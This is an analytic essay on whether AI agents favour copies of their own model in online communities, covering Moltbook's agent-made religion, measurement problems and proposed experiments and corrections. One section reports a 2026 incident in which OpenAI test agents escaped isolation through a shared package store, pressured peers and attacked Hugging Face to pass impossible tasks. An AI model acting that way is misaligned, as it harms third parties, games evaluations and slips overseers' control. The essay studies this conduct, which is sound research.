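Replies would be easier to study than votes, because the public data identify the author of each comment and lack only the model each author runs on. Based on the share of profiles in which Zerhoudi and colleagues found a model named, about 1,600 agents name their model, and fewer than 200 of those name one other than Claude. A comparison of who replies to whom would therefore include very few agents known to run on other models. It would also be a poor guide to approval, since about two thirds of comments have no argumentative connection to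 what they answer.

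## Religions and shared norms in agent communities

Crustafarianism appeared on Moltbook about a day after the site opened. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traces the religion to a post on the evening of 29 January announcing that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 "Prophet" seats left. The next day an X user called rk wrote, in a post quoted by ForkLog, that their agent had designed the faith overnight, built it a website and written its theology, and that there were 43 prophets by morning.

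The religion has five tenets and a scripture that Fortune (2026) calls "The Book of Molt". The first tenet is "Memory is Sacred".

### What counted as a follower

According to OpenClaw Directory's *crustafarianism*, a copy of the church's instructions, an agent joined by running a short script that registered it and submitted a verse to the scripture. Agents could choose whether to write their own verse, so the script presumably supplied one for those that didn't. Once all 64 Prophet seats were full, newcomers joined as "Devout Crustafarians".

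Another copy of the instructions, on Implexa, lists 64 prophets, more than 500 congregation members and more than 600 verses. Most members therefore seem to have submitted little beyond the one verse that came with joining. These are the church's own figures, and they count accounts that ran a script once. An owner could have told an agent to run it, or registered several agents. Even if the figures are accurate, the membership is only about 1% of the 55,932 agents in Li's data, which cover the site's first two weeks.

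It is also unclear who was behind the church. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* credits agents with building the website, as rk does. But the instructions name a different X account, memeothy0101, as "Prophet One". That account may belong to rk's agent or to another person.

Prior agreement could explain the interest in memory. Agents often lose track of earlier work, so copies might well write about preserving memory if asked separately. But no agent asked alone would come up with 64 Prophet seats or the church's line about a Claw reaching forth from the depths. Agents that used these details must have got them from the church's posts, its script or their owners. Joining is therefore some evidence of contact, but running a script is not a lasting change in what an agent writes.

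Self-preference could have added upvotes to the founding post, or made copies of its author more willing to accept the invitation. The record isn't enough to establish either effect, because the church's totals don't separate members by model and it is unclear whether rk's agent was one of the many that run on Claude. The limited number of seats also gave agents on any model a reason to join quickly.

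### Whether people started the viral themes

Li tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents made on their own schedule. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

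Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this standard, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

Li then looked for the first account to mention each of six viral themes. Li classified the accounts that introduced consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency as human-influenced, and the one that introduced hostility to humans as unclear. Li could not classify the first accounts to mention secret languages or to use the phrase "my human". Since no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral stories.

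This conclusion is too strong. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. On average, about two of the four would be human-influenced. Li found three.

Irregular timing is also a doubtful sign of human involvement. An agent can wake on schedule but post only when it has something to say. If it posts at random after one check in ten, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts will be about 0.95. A break in service could also make a regular agent look human-influenced, since ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 give a coefficient of 1.5. The first version of Li's paper describes the calculation but mentions no correction for such breaks.

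A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, though the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. When the site reopened on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li uses the order in which agents returned to check the method. The check matters because, in the revised data, timing was not associated with either the content of posts or the ownership of accounts.

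Human-influenced accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. The 36.9% figure matches the classification in the paper's first version, but the overall share in the revised version is 54.8%. The paper also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents resuming before people did. That contradicts the explanation for the first six hours, that people returned first.

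Li's other evidence is the decline of the viral themes after the site reopened. Consciousness fell from 10.2% of content to 4.0%, and Crustafarianism from 0.51% to 0.18%. Li takes this to mean the themes depended on people's efforts. But "my human", a phrase from Moltbook's own instructions, fell even more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%. Automated cryptocurrency messages also made up nearly all posts on 9 February, the day before Li's data end, which would have reduced the share of every other theme.

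Li cites some more direct evidence from other investigators. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day and often within seconds of one another. A single operator may have run all four. Counting those comments as separate opinions would have badly misled a reader, even if no model preferred its own writing.

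A theme that a person started can still spread because copies tend to like it. Self-preference could also contribute, but only if a copy wrote the text. Copies that upvoted the founding post could have been favouring a copy's writing if rk only suggested a religion and the agent wrote the post, but not if rk wrote it word for word.

### Talk of consciousness and memory

The first post about consciousness in Li's data dates from 28 January and compares error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an untrained system and more like careful human writing. This is weak evidence of human authorship, since a current model can easily write such a comparison. By 10 February, 14,783 posts and comments had matched Li's keywords for the theme. The keywords in the first version of the paper include "awareness" and "existence", which also appear in posts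 on other topics.

Moltbook encouraged the theme. Its instructions suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life", share something they had helped their human with, or ask for advice on a tricky problem. Some of the agreement about what to discuss therefore came from these shared instructions.

Posts on topics suggested in the agents' instructions averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for other posts. Agents may have favoured these topics because their instructions mentioned them, or the posts may have been better, since the rest included a lot of advertising. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because suggested topics were more common early on, when all kinds of posts got more votes. The comparison doesn't account for which models wrote the posts, so it can't show self-preference.

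Memory is also a practical problem for agents. When a conversation grows too long, the software compresses the earlier part, and details disappear. Astral Codex Ten covered a popular post in which an agent complained about forgetting and admitted to registering a duplicate account after forgetting the first. The agent offered tips and asked for more. Agents on different models could agree that memory is valuable because they all have this problem, even if they share no training and don't like one another's prose.

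Some evidence suggests that Claude has a particular leaning towards spiritual subjects. Astral Codex Ten reports that, according to Anthropic, two Claude instances free to talk about anything end up discussing cosmic bliss. In another Anthropic project, one AI ran a vending-machine business and a second supervised it. Staff sometimes found that the two had spent the night talking about "eternal transcendence".

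If many separate pairs drift towards the same theme, the pairs are not getting it from one another, so something in the model or its instructions must favour it. But the two instances in each pair read each other's replies, so copies might share a tendency that shows clearly only in conversation. For example, a Claude instance might hardly mention transcendence when asked one question alone, yet mention it a little more in each reply to a partner that does the same.

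Self-preference could speed up the drift if each instance responds more warmly to text in its own style. But a model that continues the mood of a conversation would drift even without self-preference. Conversations between Claude and a different model would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if the other model wrote about the same subjects in another style.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked his own agent whether its comments on Moltbook were sincere. The agent said a post about the gap between sessions had resonated with it, and that its comment was not generic because it had related the question to its current work, fixing files for a game mod. Alexander still found its comments much like everyone else's. Copies can express the same idea with details from different jobs, which makes their comments look more independent than they are.

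Owners' instructions should make copies differ more, but the effect may not last. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) interprets the drift that Feng and colleagues measured as a move towards behaviour typical of training data. If this is right, the agreement that copies had from the start would become more visible as their personas weakened, but Feng and colleagues' measurements don't show what the agents moved towards.

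Some ideas on the site clearly came from an owner's instructions. The agent that reminds an Indonesian family to pray commented on a post by an agent that felt it had a sister, saying that this probably counted as real kinship under Islamic jurisprudence. Shared training is a poor explanation for the comment, because the other agents didn't approach the question through Islamic law. If the agent with the sister had later used the idea elsewhere, that would have been good evidence of borrowing, but Alexander's essay reports only the prayer agent's comment.

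### Norms among the agents in the Hugging Face incident

Records of a security incident in July 2026 show much more clearly how agents adopt one another's ideas. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Many of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

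In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

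About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol.

The agents also shared a problem. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many were impossible, and the agents wanted a way to get a passing score anyway. They would therefore have reached much of their agreement about what to do next without exchanging any messages.

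One of their conventions shows both prior agreement and borrowing. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent found the main list of messages too crowded and created its own inbox. Wijk and colleagues think it had the idea independently, which would mean that two copies with the same problem found the same solution.

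Later, a third agent looked at an inbox that was seven minutes old and decided in its private reasoning to follow the convention. Its own inbox eventually held 124 entries. By 13 July the investigators had counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes. The agent's reasoning shows that it copied the idea from another agent, which can't be established from Moltbook's public data. The agent also thought an inbox would be easier to read than the full list, an advantage it could see without preferring a copy's writing.

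The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a task, call for a HOLD, or VETO a proposal. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent gave up the plan. In another case, a team's file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked the teammate.

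The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky proposal. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a group had ignored its requests to pause.

Words like "owner" and "veto" are common in writing about software projects, so copies would probably understand them the same way from the start. They still had to communicate to settle who owned what and which hold was in force. Self-preference could have made agents more willing to obey a hold from a copy than an equally reasonable hold from a different model, but the investigators don't report a comparison.

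### Group identity and pressure

Agents often described themselves as a "collective" or a "swarm", and other agents as their "peers". The agent that started the main board called the others a collective in its reasoning soon after they began to reply. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that this identity may have spread through the messages, and may have spread more easily between copies because an agent would also imitate its peer. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents also did this on tasks they were supposed to do alone. If OpenAI is right, the agents had less need to learn the identity from one another.

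Some agents put strong pressure on others to help the group. In one case, an agent had agreed to run a test that would probably ruin its own chance of passing, but then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent replied that its run was already spoiled and that the result could save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that continuity and fairness favoured going ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the test.

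Group behaviour could also override an agent's doubts. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across instances of a model. If one copy joins because its peers have, many others may too, and each new participant makes that reason look stronger to the next.

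Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Most of them also had reasons of their own, so the high rate may overstate how much they were conforming. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The classifiers found an interest in how the test was scored in 97 cases, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help peers or the collective in 21. An agent that wanted information about the scoring could have joined without caring about the group.

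These counts are uncertain, partly because of possible self-preference. The classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators had little time to check the results. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. Sol may have been lenient because the reasoning came from itself or a closely related model, or because it tends to adopt the perspective of any long transcript. Having another developer's model classify the same transcripts would help distinguish between these explanations.

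Copies may also find one another's messages easier to understand. Agents wrote in extremely compressed phrases that others often understood at once, even when the messages seemed to give too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that shared training and similar tasks made this possible. An agent is more likely to answer a request it understands, so copies could help one another more without rating one another's writing more highly. This resembles the familiarity account, except that the advantage is easier comprehension.

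The board had no votes, so a preference for copies would have to show in which messages agents answered and whose requests they followed. Unlike Moltbook's public data, the records usually let investigators trace a message to the agent that wrote it and that agent's model. Wijk and colleagues don't report whether agents on the research model treated one another differently from how they treated agents on Sol. The comparison would be uneven, since only 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from a search for users of the board came from Sol. Even equal treatment would not rule out self-preference, because models sometimes favour writing by related models as well as their own.

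## How to test for self-preference in a community and correct for it

To measure self-preference in a forum, researchers need to know which model cast each vote and which model wrote each post. Neither Moltbook's public data nor the records of the Hugging Face incident provide this information, so researchers would have to build their own forum or persuade the operators of an existing one to record which model each agent uses. Even then, a high rate of likes between copies wouldn't be enough to show self-preference, because the model may like posts from all models at a high rate or may write the best posts.

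### Like rates for two voters and two authors

Suppose agents on models A and B vote on thousands of posts by both models, with these invented like rates.

| Voters | Posts by A | Posts by B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Agents on B | 26% | 20% | 6 points |
| Difference | 14 points | 10 points | 4 points |

A's agents like each other's posts ten points more often than they like B's posts. But B's agents also like A's posts more, by six points, so A probably writes better posts. That leaves four points that better writing doesn't explain. Comparing the voters instead of the authors gives the same result. A's agents like A's posts 14 points more often than B's agents do, but they also like B's posts ten points more often than B's agents do.

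Statisticians call the remainder an interaction, the part of a rate that depends on the particular combination of voter and author. *Who Judges Matters* expresses it as

P(*j*, *c*) = μ + *a*ⱼ + *b*꜀ + γⱼ꜀

where μ is the overall average, *a* is the generosity of voter *j*, *b* is the general appeal of author *c*, and γ is the interaction. In the table the average is 29%, A's agents are six points above it and A's posts are four points above it. Without an interaction, A's agents would like A's posts 39% of the time. Each of the four rates is one point away from what generosity and appeal predict, which together makes the four points.

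With only two models, we can't tell how much each one favours its own posts. A might favour its own by four points, B might, or each might by two. A third model helps if it is neutral. If its agents like A's posts eight points more often than B's, then A and B each favour their own by two.

The calculation also assumes that generosity adds the same number of percentage points to every rate. A's agents like B's posts 1.5 times as often as B's agents do. If generosity multiplies rates instead, A's agents would like A's posts 39% of the time (1.5 × 26%) without any self-preference, leaving only one percentage point for self-preference to explain. *Play Favorites* addresses a similar problem by adding human ratings of each text. Its statistical model allows judges to differ in how much their scores rise with quality before estimating how much extra each judge gives its own texts and those of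 its relatives.

Researchers would need about 4,000 independent votes for each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point interaction, and about 63,000 for each to detect a one-point interaction. Votes by copies on the same post are far from independent, so collecting more posts is better than having more copies vote on a few.

### A proposed experiment

The first part of the proposed experiment would test votes on single posts. People and six models, two of them from the same family, would write posts on the same topics. The researchers would assign the view that each post defends, so that every author argues both that memory is sacred and that it is only storage. If authors chose their own views, copies might vote for each other's posts just because they agree with them. Other posts would give practical advice, such as how to organise memory files, and some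 would contain a mistake.

New agents running on the same six models would then see posts one at a time and upvote, downvote or move on. Half would see the original wording, and half would see a paraphrase by a model from a different family than any of the voters. The researchers would also choose at random whether to name no author, the voter's own model or a different model, so voters could not tell from the label who really wrote the post.

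The second experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* comes closest to this. Ten judges rated selections of story ideas under labels that attributed them either to the judge itself or to another language model, whether or not this was true. Scores were 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale under the "own" label, and all ten judges favored that label. The real source changed scores by only 0.02 points. However, the researchers paired selections that the same judge had scored almost equally without labels, which would have removed most of any self-preference in those scores. The proposed experiment should match posts by outside ratings instead.

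The researchers repeated the test with research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Because a label can make a judge harsher on some questions, an experiment on voting should use the kind of vote that agents cast on a forum rather than a set of ratings.

The four views predict different results.

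| View | Original wording, no label | Paraphrase by an outside model | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Voters favour their own model's posts. | The preference shrinks as voters become less able to pick out those posts. | The name of the voter's own model can replace recognition and raise votes. |
| Familiar text | Voters favour predictable posts, which are mostly their own model's. | The preference follows the predictability of the new wording. | No effect. |
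| Judging error | Voters treat equally good posts equally. They approve mistakes they would make themselves, whoever wrote the post. | Nothing changes, because the mistakes are still there. | No effect. |
| Group labels | Voters have no preference for their own model's posts. | Nothing changes. | Votes follow the label, true or false. |

More than one view may be right, and the results would then reflect a combination of effects. Paraphrasing also tends to make a post both less recognisable and less familiar. To separate the first two views, the researchers could ask other copies which posts they wrote and calculate each post's perplexity where the model allows it. If strangers' posts do as well as copies' posts at the same perplexity, recognition isn't needed to explain the preference. If copies' posts still do better, mainly when copies can identify them, familiarity alone doesn't explain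 it.

A test should include both agents that reason before voting and agents that don't, because reasoning removed most of the effect of labels in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues.

### Separating votes, ranking and adoption

In the second part, agents would write, read and vote in small forums over many rounds. Half the forums would have seventy agents on A and thirty on B, and the other half the reverse. If A's views spread even where A is the minority, they may simply be more persuasive. The researchers would also vary whether agents see vote totals and whether votes decide the order of posts.

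| Order of posts | Totals hidden | Totals visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Votes depend on the posts and the voters' own preferences. | Visible popularity can also influence votes. |
| Ranked by votes | Position can also influence votes. | Both can, as on a normal forum. |

The random forums with hidden totals would show the voting bias by itself. Comparing them with the other three would show how much visible totals and ranking add, a comparison that Usman and Williamson's testbed didn't allow.

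Another group of agents would write on the same topics without reading anyone else's posts, to measure prior agreement. After the last round, the researchers would remove the feed, let the agents do other work for a while, and ask both groups to write again. Adoption would be the increase in a view among agents that read the forum minus the increase among those that didn't. This test would require agents with lasting memory.

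In a final set of forums, the researchers would keep the ranked feed but subtract the self-preference estimated in the first part before ranking posts. If the majority model's views spread just as far in these forums, self-preference contributes little to adoption, even if it clearly affects votes. Since agents in one forum influence one another, each forum counts as a single observation, and the researchers would need dozens of forums of each kind.

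### Dependence on the design

Results from a simulated forum may depend on details that seem unimportant. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Every agent was given the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but the format of the persona varied. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with a bulleted persona than with one in plain prose. Changing the format changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only one in DeepSeek-V3.2.

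The researchers also simulated a social network of 100 agents with opinions on AI regulation. When they lengthened the feed from five posts to ten, the share of interaction between agents on the same side rose from 54.2% to 56.8%. The length of the agents' memory had no significant effect. But the simulation kept every agent's opinion fixed, so this result doesn't show whether memory affects which opinions agents adopt.

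Ye and colleagues argue that the stronger a claim is, the more alternative designs it should survive. The proposed experiment should therefore use at least two persona formats and two feed sizes, and be repeated with different sets of models. A format that makes one model's agents more generous to every author would mostly cancel out of the interaction, but it would still change which posts reach the top. These checks are therefore more important for the forums than for the votes on single posts.

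### Changing how a model judges

One way to correct self-preference in a community is to change the models that vote. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it judges. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and counted its choice as correct if it matched the majority of three other models.

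They made the pattern in two ways. In the first, they took the average difference between the model's activations when it made unbiased choices and when it made biased ones. In the second, they trained a pattern to make the model choose the rival's summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own. With authorship hidden, the table compares both methods to fine-tuning the model on examples of good and bad choices.

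| Method | Biased votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering with the average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering with a trained pattern | 97% | 47% | 50% |

A written reminder about self-preference reversed none of the biased votes. The paper also reports that the reminder reversed every correct vote Llama had cast for itself, a result odd enough that it may be a mistake.

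The first kind of steering reached 97% mostly by turning Llama against its own summaries, good or bad. Suppose that out of 100 votes, Llama casts 50 correct votes for itself, 30 correct votes for the rival and 20 biased votes. At the rates in the table, the number of correct votes would go from 80 to about 82 after fine-tuning, 61 after steering with the trained pattern and 49 after steering with the average difference. Fine-tuning corrects only half of the bias, but it is the only one of the three methods that increases the total number of correct votes.

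In a community, this kind of steering would reduce the votes that copies give one another, including deserved ones. It would also be hard to apply, because owners can only steer a model if they can change its activations. They can't do this for a Claude agent that calls the model through Anthropic's servers.

A milder approach is to ask for judgments on specific qualities. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked judges to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from one of them, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly. A forum could put similar questions in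 its instructions, although agents might not answer them carefully before each upvote.

Yang and colleagues also found that some models favour their own answers and others favour other models' answers. They took pairs of answers that two outside models had scored almost equally, and measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than the other model's. Across 20 models, the result ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude chose its own answer in both orders only 19% of the time, and the other model's answer 42% of the time. The medical study found that newer Claude models favoured their own answers, so the direction may depend on the version, the task or the outside judges. A fixed discount on votes between copies would reduce the error for some models and increase it for others.

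### Hiding the author's style

A forum could also change the wording of posts. Mahbub and Feng repeated their test, which replaces two words with synonyms, on four more judges. The table shows how often each judge chose a rival's correct answer over its own wrong one.

| Judge | Correct before synonyms | Correct after synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
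| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The gains are useful but small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The matched control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* suggests that many of those votes may be ordinary mistakes, which disguising the answers will not correct. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.

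Lost familiarity may explain part of the gains. Kimi K2's overall accuracy at recognising its own answers barely fell, from 67.0% to 65.9%.

Rewriting code in a different style had a similar effect. Llama 3.3 70B chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own faulty one 39% of the time before the researchers restyled the faulty program, and 50% afterwards. The restyled programs produced the same outputs as the originals, so a change in quality is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of the comparisons with other models involved only a handful of programs.

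On a forum, the server could replace a few words in each post before agents read it, and show people the original. This would remove some of the votes agents cast because they like a post's style, but they would still vote for posts whose opinions they share. It could also damage posts in which exact wording matters, such as commands or quotations. Having one model rewrite every post would be riskier. If models favour familiar text, copies of that model would approve of every post more, because the whole site would be in the style they like best. Hiding authors' names is easier, but it had little effect in the medical study.

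### Counting votes differently

A forum can also change how it counts votes without changing the posts or the voters. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six GPT and Claude models rank one another's answers, and compared the results with and without each model's ranking of itself. On general questions, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave itself an average rank of 2.52, while the other five models gave it 2.93. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a larger gap, giving itself 3.02 while the others gave it 3.93.

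The researchers combined the rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the order that disagrees with the individual rankings on as few pairs as possible. When they then left out the ranks that models gave themselves, GPT-4o moved from 2.40 to 2.71, and Haiku moved only from 3.98 to 4.02. Combining several judges had already removed most of Haiku's advantage.

This works because each model had only one vote in six. In a community where 70 of 100 agents run on the same model, leaving out the author's own vote still leaves 69 from its copies. Kemeny–Young doesn't solve this either, because if more than half of the voters submit the same ranking, that ranking always wins.

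Leaving out votes from copies of a post's author creates a new problem. Suppose seventy agents run on A and thirty on B, with the like rates in the first table. These are the results for one post by each model.

| Method of counting | Post by A | Post by B |
|---|---|---|
| All votes except the author's | 35.4 likes | 26.8 likes |
| Only votes from the other model | 7.8 likes out of 30 | 21 likes out of 70 |
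| Like rate among A's agents | 40% | 30% |
| Like rate among B's agents | 26% | 20% |
| Average of the two like rates | 33% | 25% |

When votes from copies are excluded, B's post has the higher like rate, 30% against 26%, even though both groups of agents prefer A's post. This happens because the remaining votes on B's post come only from A's generous agents, while those on A's post come only from B's stricter agents. Reporting the rates separately for each family of voters avoids this problem and shows whether approval extends beyond the author's own family. If the forum needs a single score, it can average the families' rates equally, so that having more accounts doesn't give a family more influence.

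The mix of voters affects the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, a panel with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed the result in between 2.2% and 13.4% of comparisons. A forum could run a similar check and publish how its top posts would change if it excluded each family's votes in turn.

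All of these methods require the forum to know which model each voter uses. Owners could misreport the model, and weighting families equally would give them a reason to claim a rare one, because a few accounts would then control a whole family's score. The forum would also have to record views to calculate rates, since forums report likes but seldom how many agents saw a post without liking it. Counting by family also misses preferences that families share, such as a liking for machine-written prose.

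None of these corrections is designed to remove prior agreement. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for correlated votes, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A preference for their own writing is unlikely to have caused these shared errors, because the judges were assigning labels such as "contradiction".

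At the same correlation, seventy votes would be worth about 2.5 independent ones, and adding more voters would never raise that above 2.6. In the earlier memory post example, the fifty upvotes from prior agreement would remain even after a perfect correction for self-preference. A forum could show readers how much the models already agreed by asking new copies of each model for their opinion before they read anything, and publishing the answers beside the vote.
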